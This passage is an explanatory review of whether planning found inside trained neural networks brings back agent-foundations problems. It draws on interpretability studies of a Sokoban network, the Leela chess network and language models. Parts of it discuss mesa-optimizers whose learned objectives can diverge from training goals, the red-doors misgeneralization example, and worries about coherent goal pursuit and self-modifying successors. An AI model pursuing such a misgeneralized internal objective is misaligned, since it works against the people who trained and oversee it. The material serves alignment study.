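# Does planning found inside neural networks bring back the problems of agent foundations?

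## The problems, the case for dropping them, and why learned planning matters

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goal-pursuing agents are and how they could reliably reason, choose and change themselves. It developed within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and mostly studied hypothetical agents. When neural networks became the usual way to build AI, many researchers concluded that the problems it studied did not apply to these networks. More recently, researchers have looked inside trained networks and found that some plan ahead, although nobody programmed them to. This raises the question of whether those problems apply after all.

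### The ideal agent and its problems

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the field's founding agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. Their case for starting with theory draws on the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves and replies. No machine can build the whole tree, but nobody could explain why a practical chess program should be trusted without understanding the idea. Soares and Fallenstein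 wanted a similar theoretical ideal for intelligence in general.

The field's usual starting point was the expected utility maximizer, an agent that assigns each outcome a fixed number and makes the choices with the highest probability-weighted average. Given a choice between a certain outcome worth 4 and a coin flip between outcomes worth 10 and 0, it takes the coin flip, because the average is 5. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes the general form of such an agent. It has a world-model, which describes how states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states, and a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete course of events. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the world-model determines how likely each course of events is under each policy. The agent adopts the policy with the highest expected utility.

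Over a series of choices, this means looking ahead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes an agent that, at each fork, takes the branch whose later options include the best gamble. The paper stresses that the agent can rank final outcomes in any way. Levine sees the computation required as the serious drawback, because updating beliefs exactly takes a lot of computation and the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially.

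Three problems about such agents matter for learned planning.

An agent's choices are coherent if one utility function could describe them all. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade around the circle and end up poorer. So-called coherence theorems derive a utility function from conditions that rule out inconsistencies of this kind. The worry is that capable systems will become coherent and then pursue a slightly wrong utility function as hard as they would the right one.

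An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in which its model describes the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces the ontology in which its goal is defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the standard example. An agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, understood as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Until the goal is translated into the new ontology, the agent cannot evaluate its plans.

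An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its goals and its way of making decisions even if it could change them. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models this property with "tiling" agents, which approve successors much like themselves, including in their goals, generation after generation. Agents that require logical proof face an obstacle from Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility instead.

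### The dissolution argument

The dissolution argument holds that these problems came from assuming idealized utility maximizers and disappear for trained networks. One forum answer spells this out by attributing three assumptions to agent foundations as it stood before large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots:

- The decision process is separable from the ontology, so that one could detach it and connect it to a different world-model.
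- The decision process is simple enough for humans to understand, and its description is much shorter than that of the ontology.
- As AI systems become more powerful, their decision processes approach a theoretical ideal, which is also short enough to write down.

According to this answer, language models satisfy none of them. A single network contains both the world-model and the decision process, mixed together. It learns concepts such as "hypothesis" and "causality" during training and stores them as messily as any other concept, using the same components for several unrelated purposes. Nobody can extract the reasoning and use it in another model. In a larger network, the decision-making is more spread out and harder to understand.

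The attribution looks fair on separability. Soares and Fallenstein's ontology problem is how to find goals given in one vocabulary within a world-model given in another, which presupposes that the goals exist apart from the model. Simplicity is also nearly explicit in the work on successors. The agent there would like to conclude that its successor's thinking is sound because the successor thinks as it does and its own thinking is sound. That argument requires a way of thinking compact enough to state.

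The charge that the agenda assumes systems converge to an ideal is weaker. One of the agenda's main topics was logical uncertainty, the condition of a reasoner that cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Shannon's tree was also useful, although no program came close to completing it. An ideal can serve as a standard of comparison even if no one predicts that real systems will reach it. But this defence does not cover the worry about coherence, which was a prediction about what capable systems would become.

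Another complaint is that the theory assumes too little. According to *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, much of the older work assumed only that future systems would maximize expected utility. The essay says that assuming more about a system gives researchers more to prove or test, but also raises the risk that the assumptions turn out false. It recommends assuming that future systems will be neural networks and studying how such networks learn.

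Defenders answer that the theory is meant to describe agents in general rather than current systems. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares it to the theory of computation, which applies whatever a computer is made of and which mathematicians could develop before anyone had built one. On this view, agency does not depend on what the agent is made of either, and experiments on existing models would not help because those models do not yet display it. A reader of the deep-learning essay guessed that a general theory is also needed because human values would have to survive both the arrival of powerful neural networks and the later stage when those networks design successors that work differently.

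In a long comment under Altair's essay, a reader objects to this reply. Humans and current models are both somewhat agent-like and available to study, so if the theory doesn't apply to either, the commenter asks why anyone should trust it about superintelligence. Altair responded that the whole point was eventual application, but that after three years of work there was not yet a theory definite enough to check. The analogy with computation therefore remains a hope, since many things that make intuitive sense have never received a tidy formal theory.

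Both the critics and the defenders of the old theory assumed that trained networks contain little that resembles the theory's agents. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, which defends the theory, grants the critics' point that language models contain no "homunculus", a small schemer pursuing aims of its own. The critics concluded from this that the theory was mistaken, while the essay concludes that language models are the wrong place to look. A network that has learned to plan resembles the theory's agents in at least one respect, so the discovery matters to both sides.

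### Planning, search and mesa-optimizers

Search means going through a set of candidates and keeping those that do well by some criterion. Planning is narrower than search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) treats a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and sets three conditions for planning. The system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

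In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards for its actions, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Some of these systems are designed to plan. MuZero, for example, has an explicit model of its environment, and its programmers gave it a tree-search algorithm to run on that model. A model-free system has no explicit model of its environment, so any planning it does is learned. Bush and colleagues found learned planning in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicts moves about 50 steps ahead.

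Alignment researchers described something close to this before anyone had looked inside such a network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If that search produces a network that is also an optimizer, the network is called a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its internal objective is called the mesa-objective. The programmers never specify the mesa-objective directly, and it can differ from the objective used in training.

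Their toy example is a maze-solving system that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. The system may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nothing in training distinguishes the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, a system that learned to look for red things will navigate competently to the wrong place.

Because this definition requires internal search, it excludes things that only look like optimizers from the outside. A bottle cap runs no search, though one could describe it as maximizing the amount of water kept in the bottle. It is the result of a person's search for a good design. Expected utility theory can assign a utility function to almost anything from the outside, whereas Hubinger and colleagues wanted a definition based on what happens inside the system. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization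 is notoriously difficult to define and that the group had chosen a very mechanistic definition.

Why would training produce a searcher that nobody asked for? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the remaining options. Training can spend f(x) bits on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself whenever it acts. The rest goes into tuning fixed habits, and that effort has to stretch over all N situations. Each situation then receives

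(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the share from fixed habits shrinks while x stays whole, so variety favours search. If the ability cost x² bits, for instance, the best x would be N/2, as long as training could afford it. At the other extreme, simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly and a searcher would gain nothing. The 2019 paper admits that the model rests on questionable simplifications. It also predicted that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, would be more prone to mesa-optimization, and the Sokoban networks are recurrent.

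However, a learned planner need not be a mesa-optimizer. Bush and colleagues require that a network evaluate its plans, while the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective. A network might discard a route that runs into a wall without having anything like a score. Even having a score doesn't guarantee that a network's objectives are coherent. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

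### The revival argument

The revival argument claims that internal planning in trained networks makes the problems of agent foundations apply again. Stated in one breath it sounds like a single inference, from planning to a self-preserving utility maximizer. It is really a chain of five claims:

1. The network plans. This would be false if trained habits merely produced behaviour that looks like planning from outside.
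2. It ranks plans by an internal criterion. A network could instead extend whichever path resembles those that worked in training, and stop when the path connects.
3. The ranking is coherent over distant outcomes. A criterion that orders routes through one puzzle may have no application to anything after the puzzle ends, and a criterion that shifts with the context may not add up to one ranking at all.
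4. The system can revise its world model. Levine's textbook agent updates its beliefs inside a model that stays fixed, and a network whose weights no longer change after training may do no more than that. A crisis requires new basic objects, and a goal that depended on the old ones.
5. It can change itself or choose a successor. A Sokoban player can move up, down, left or right. None of those moves touches its own weights.

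Each link can fail while the others hold. Software that installs its own updates replaces itself without ranking any outcomes, and a planner with a perfectly consistent criterion may be unable to change itself. The problems also depend on different links. Coherence is worrying only if the system ranks outcomes far beyond its present task. An ontological crisis doesn't require such a broad ranking. The goal of de Blanc's agent concerns only the temperature of one region, but the crisis still occurs because the model in which that goal is defined changes. For reflective instability, the system must be able to act on its own goals or those of whatever replaces it, and must have some reason to prefer one version to another. So evidence that a network plans could bring back one problem without bringing back the others.

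The bounded-tool view holds that the later links fail. Someone who holds it can accept everything researchers have found about internal planning, and even an internal criterion for choosing among plans. They deny that the criterion extends to distant outcomes, that the planner keeps an old goal while rebuilding its picture of the world, and that it has any stake in its own future design. Such a planner is closer to a route-finder than to the agent described in the theory. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* defends a related position about large general-purpose networks, on the grounds that thinking can largely be separated from wanting. Its author favours modular designs such as Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services". Hubinger and colleagues likewise suggested that dividing work among many narrow services might make mesa-optimizers less likely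 to arise.

The hardest task for the bounded-tool view is to explain why the later links fail. In a Sokoban player, they could fail because learned planning is by nature local and tied to its task, or because Sokoban offers nothing else to plan about, since the rules never change and the player never gets to pick its successor. Only the first explanation would give reason to expect the links to fail in more capable systems too. A puzzle-playing network can show that planning alone is not enough to bring the old problems back, but not which explanation is right.

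## How a network trained on Sokoban makes a plan

The revival argument begins with the claim that some trained networks plan. The clearest evidence comes from a small network that plays Sokoban. Researchers first noticed that it behaved like a planner, then found plans in its activations, and later identified many of the weights that build those plans.

### The game and the network

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls, floor squares, boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time and must get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can never be moved out, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In its general form the game is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's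 size.

The levels in this research measure 10 by 10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The network receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, −0.1 for every step and +10 for solving the level. The median solution in the training set takes 30 steps, which gives a total reward of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 if the network pushes each box onto a target once and never pushes one off. Ten wasted steps reduce the total by only 1, while failing to solve the level forfeits the bonus of 10.

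Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They built it from standard components and gave it neither a planning algorithm nor a model of the game. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs them three times per move. It has about 1.29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, compare this with the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

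The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the board square by square. Each of the three layers has 32 channels. Small filters called kernels compute the new value at each square from earlier values at that square and its eight neighbours, often in other channels. Information therefore travels one square per update, except for a pooled summary that reaches the whole grid at once. One run through the three layers is called a tick. After three ticks, a final block of the network chooses a move and estimates the reward still to come. The channels keep their contents for the next move, so the network can continue earlier work.

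### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should cope with unfamiliar positions, learn from relatively few examples and do better when it has more time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A network with a built-in component for simulating the future reached 84%. After training on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the difference was 33.5 points. The larger network also handled levels with seven boxes, though it had seen only four in training.

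Researchers tested whether extra time helped the network by making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these steps, the network processed the same picture repeatedly. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times in a row. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained and released their own copy of DRC(3,3) in 2024, and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports solve rates of 76.6% without the extra steps and 81.3% with them. On hard levels, the rate rose from 42.8% to 49.7%. Much of the gain came from avoiding greedy mistakes. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, going without them led it to push the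 first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

The 2024 study also found that on some levels the player walks in a circle before it touches any box and ends up where it started. This lowers its reward and changes nothing on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues called it pacing and suspected that it gives the network more time to compute before a push that the player cannot undo. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early cycles. In another test, they replaced each cycle with as many thinking steps as the cycle had taken. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed its original route for 30 steps or more.

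They also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, which was penalized less than walking. The smaller the penalty, the more often the player stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Some cycles persisted, and those may be accidents. Failing a level reduces the reward much more than a few idle steps do, so it makes sense that training would preserve the habit.

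### Finding the plan inside the network

None of this behaviour proves that the network represents its future moves. Bush and colleagues looked for such representations in a DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For every square, one probe predicted which direction the next box to leave it would go, or that no box would leave it again. Another did the same for the direction from which the player would next arrive. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at that square. Probes that received the picture of the board instead did much worse, so the network had already computed most of what the probes needed to predict its play.

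When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. From one tick to the next, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes an obvious route turned out to be impossible and a longer one took its place. When the player had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan came to match the player's later moves more and more closely.

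They then tried to change the plan. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. Along the short route they added the activation pattern that the probe associated with "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the required direction. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in about 30% of the player levels and at most 32% of the box levels. The plans therefore influence behaviour in these simple levels.

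The 2024 study used harder, standard levels. Its box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Edits to the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end. By the same measure, edits to the player's direction worked only 20.7% of the time. In difficult levels, the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

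How the network arrived at its plan was less clear. The 2024 team found no internal score for whole plans, and the levels where the network needed more thinking steps were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do more work. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the best.

A later experiment also suggests that the plan is easier to find than the process behind it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained network and asked whether it planned, but withheld the results of Bush and colleagues. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings. They did best at decoding the plan but missed that it grows from both ends. The check was not fully independent, because Chung had co-authored the original study.

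### How the weights build a plan

In a 2025 paper later published at ICLR 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of the network they had released in 2024. They inspected all 96 channels and found that they could read much of the plan without probes.

The network stores its plan in what are called path channels. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel means that the player will push a box down from that square. Twenty channels represent the movements of boxes, ten represent those of the player, and another 29 combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is over, and the later move then passes to a short-term channel.

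**Starting paths.** Kernels that process the picture of the board activate path channels around the boxes, the player and the targets. The first moves near a box lead away from it, while those near a target lead towards it.

Plan extension kernels lengthen these path fragments. If a box-down channel is active at a square, the forward kernel also activates it at the square below, where the box would land. The backward kernel activates it at the square above, where the box would have to come from. Other kernels add turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, such as from down to right. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

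**Pruning.** Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and other negative signals stop a path from running past a box or target. The extension kernels spread negative values along a path just as they spread positive ones. When a path ends at a wall, its last few moves weaken first, and the weakening spreads back towards the path's origin. Another path can then replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

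Sometimes several short-term channels are active at one square, but a box can leave it in only one direction at a time. The channels suppress one another until only the strongest stays active. This winner-takes-all mechanism does not affect the long-term channels, so it does not erase later moves in the plan.

To turn the plan into actions, kernels copy the box moves into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player must stand behind the box to push it. The player's channels also extend a path from the player to the box. Four other channels extract the next move from this path, and another four spread it across the grid, where the final block uses it. After each move, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan that the player has just carried out.

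The extension kernels amount to part of a transition model, a description of which state follows from each action. They encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative values exclude pushes into walls. The network learned these rules even though its training was model-free. However, the researchers have identified only how the network represents the movement of individual boxes and the player, not a simulator that produces complete future boards.

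The objection in the dissolution argument was that real networks mix the world-model with the decision process. The Sokoban network does mix them, since the same kernels predict where a push leads and pass on the signals that determine whether a path survives. People can still understand much of the decision process, which shows that a process can be hard to separate from a world-model without being impossible to understand. However, the objection was about language models, which are far larger.

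### A small level worked by hand

A simplified version of a level from the 2025 study shows how the steps fit together. The room has four rows and four columns, with walls only around the edge. A box stands in row 2, column 2, written (2,2), and the target is in the bottom right corner at (4,4). The box can go down twice then right twice, or right twice then down twice. The example ignores zigzag routes, which are equally short, because the kernels for turns are weaker.

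| Stage | Active squares, down channel | Active squares, right channel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2,2), (3,4) | (2,2), (4,3) |
| After one extension | (2,2), (3,2), (2,4), (3,4) | (2,2), (2,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
| After the choice | (2,2), (3,2) | (4,2), (4,3) |

At the start, both directions are active at the box. The two pushes that could finish the level, right from (4,3) and down from (3,4), are also active.

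Next, the extension kernels add a square to each fragment. The path down from the box gains (3,2), and the path to the right gains (2,3). The kernels also work backwards from the target, adding (4,2) and (2,4). A push down from (3,2) moves the box to (4,2), where the right channel is already active, so the fragments meet and the down-first route is complete. The fragments of the right-first route meet at (2,4) in the same way. Another extension would add a push down from (4,2) into the wall, but negative values prevent this.

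Both routes are now complete, and they compete at the box's own square. Suppose that the down channel has a value of 0.55 there and the right channel 0.50. Suppose also that with each update, a channel adds half its own value and subtracts half its rival's. After one update the values are

down: 0.55 + 0.275 − 0.25 = 0.575

right: 0.50 + 0.25 − 0.275 = 0.475

The difference between down and right has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. Three updates later it is 0.80, with down at 0.925 and right at 0.125. The rest of the right-first route fades once it is no longer connected to the box.

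These numbers are invented, but the real network behaved similarly. Both routes were visible at first, with similar values at the box. The down-first route won within about two steps because the down channel's self-reinforcing connection happens to be slightly stronger. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

Adding a wall at (3,4) stops any box from moving down the last column. The wall creates a negative value in the down channel at (3,4). The extension kernels carry it up to (2,4) and then left through (2,3) to the box at (2,2). There it lowers the value for moving right, so the network chooses the down-first route even if that route started with a slightly lower value.

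### Tests of the explanation

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should lower the solve rate more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting the stored values of chosen channels to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the current picture, which removed only what those channels had carried over from earlier steps. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6% when they erased the memory of the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they erased that of the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

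They also edited the channels to change the player's next move. The table gives the share of attempts that worked, alongside the generous measure for the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
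| Box direction, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player direction, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because they come from channels just before the network's output. The score for the box path channels is better evidence, although its advantage over the box probe is within the margin of error. The player's path channels scored lower, partly because they influence a move only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one.

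Another experiment tested the pruning. In a larger level, a path growing backward from the target hit a wall, and negative values then spread along it until a different route replaced it. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the path and planned to push the box straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, wherever a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from the competition between directions, which probably explains some of the difference.

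All these tests used a single trained network. To see whether others learn the same method, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. Each had short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the expected competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately well with the labels people had assigned in the first network. The researchers also compared only the networks' structure and did not repeat the erasures and edits. The results are good evidence that training reliably produces the same parts, but weaker evidence that those parts do the same job in every network.

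### Does extra time only deepen feature extraction?

The gain from thinking steps may not be a sign of planning. Running the same layers more often resembles adding layers to an ordinary network, and a deeper network can recognize more complicated patterns in the current position. Perhaps the extra steps help the network recognize that a box beside a certain corner should be pushed left, without any representation of what happens afterwards. Guez and colleagues' experiments alone cannot exclude this.

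The probe results make it less likely. During pacing, the accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times when the player was not pacing. The plan also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. Bush and colleagues tested their network at intervals early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. But these results are not conclusive, because better pattern recognition could also make future moves easier to predict.

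*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on the same collection of Sokoban levels. The network runs a single block of layers repeatedly and stops when its choice of move has settled. With each loop, probes could predict the pushes of an optimal solution more accurately. In levels it went on to solve, the network also used more loops when more pushes remained. These results make it less likely that the effect is specific to the DRC design. But the probe results are evidence about what can be predicted from the network's internal state, and they leave open what the loops compute.

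The analysis of DRC(3,3)'s weights shows that, during the additional ticks, identifiable kernels add the next square to a path, pass back the effect of an obstacle and resolve conflicts between directions. This can be described as both deeper feature extraction and planning, since each step is an ordinary convolution, but the features represent future moves and the kernels compute where those moves lead. A network without recurrence could in principle do the same work in successive layers, and Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in one such network.

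In 2024, the researchers doubted that the network searched. Its weights also show a process more like search than the earlier results suggested, since the network can represent competing paths at the same time and keep the stronger one. However, it settles conflicts one square at a time and does not appear to give each complete plan a total score. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the network a mesa-optimizer, although its path values only partly resemble an internal objective.

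### What remains unexplained

The explanation of DRC(3,3) is incomplete even for Sokoban. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no clear meaning. The tidy extension kernels are averages, and most individual kernels differ from the ideal pattern, often because they are shifted or have an extra square or two.

The account mostly explains how a single box gets to a target, but a real level has four boxes. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Nobody has worked out how the network decides when to switch. Moving the player or changing an obstacle slightly can also make the network choose a different plan, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better.

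It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond this design and this game. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures may learn different algorithms. Sokoban suits the DRC unusually well because the network's channels have the same layout as the board and each push moves a box by one square. The network can therefore extend a plan one square at a time, even on 40-by-40 boards after some adjustment of its weights. In chess, a single move can take a piece across the whole board, and a language model has no board on which to represent a path.

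## How far ahead chess networks and language models plan internally

Researchers have also looked for internal planning in a strong chess network and in language models, where the planning horizon (how far ahead a plan reaches) is usually much shorter than the Sokoban network's 50 steps. The numbers are hard to compare because a step in chess may depend on an opponent's reply, while a step in a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word). Short horizons would support the bounded-tool view, since a system whose plans never reach distant outcomes has little need to rank them.

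### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree-search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass through its 15 layers. Without search, it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned from tree searches by an earlier version of the engine, so looking ahead internally would have helped it match their results.

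The team counted each player's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third. From 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, because easier puzzles might require no look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, what it stores about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

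Leela keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

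Attention heads copy information between positions in a transformer, and one head in the twelfth layer often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, while probes on a network with random weights reached 15%.

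Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two first moves of roughly equal merit. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it compares alternatives. Cruz also found that the fifth move influences the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, left only a weak trace and seems close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

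It is less clear how general this ability is. The same attention head carries information from the third move to the first and from the fifth to earlier ones, which is consistent with a general method. But the network relies on different heads depending on whether the line ends in checkmate and which squares the moves share. Cruz could not rule out that the network uses sophisticated pattern matching instead.

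Later work disputes how much the look-ahead determines what the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, after each layer, the move that Leela would choose. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but was replaced by another before the end, and repeated the earlier tests on them. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy and cutting the connection in the twelfth layer still made the correct move less likely.

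The last layers seem to override the look-ahead with a preference for safer moves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3%, Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When the researchers shifted the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective did not cause these errors, because the tree search that generates training examples strongly favoured the correct move in these positions.

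Leela has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. So the network contains two evaluations that disagree, and the better one does not decide the move. A plan found inside a network is therefore weaker evidence of what the network will do, since anyone who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all of these positions.

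### What counts as planning in a language model

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. Later passes can use the activations of earlier ones, so a plan formed at one word could influence much later words. Such planning is called latent when it happens in the activations and not in the text.

One way to look for planning is to train a probe to predict a model's future words. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe isn't enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, yet a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

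Their own definition has two conditions, and both concern causes:

- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

A model plans only if it represents a later step and also uses that representation to choose earlier ones. When a language model reads "The capital of Texas", for instance, it may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it has retrieved the answer early without using it to choose the word that comes before. The chess network Leela comes closer to meeting the second condition, because information about the third move affects which first move it plays.

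### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". It has to write the article first, but the correct article depends on a noun it has not yet written.

Researchers tested five openly available Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They analyzed the models' computations with transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity down into features, most of which respond to a single concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". These activate features that promote "an", the article that fits "accountant", and the model writes it.

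The researchers then set the planning features to zero, which made the model less likely to write "an" where it had correctly done so before. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to write it. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". That article is far more common in English and seems to be the default, so the plan matters when the model has to write something else.

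Hanna and Ameisen's results weigh against two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When they held all other features fixed, so that only this direct influence remained, the effect was much weaker. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number, and it is much less plausible that the model treats "is 1" as a single word.

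Success depended on model size. All five models usually wrote "a" when it was required, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had planning features, but far fewer of these features were active when the models failed. Even in the largest model, this planning extends only one word beyond the next word.

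### Planning a line of verse

The best evidence for a longer plan comes from rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen modelled their definition on it. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

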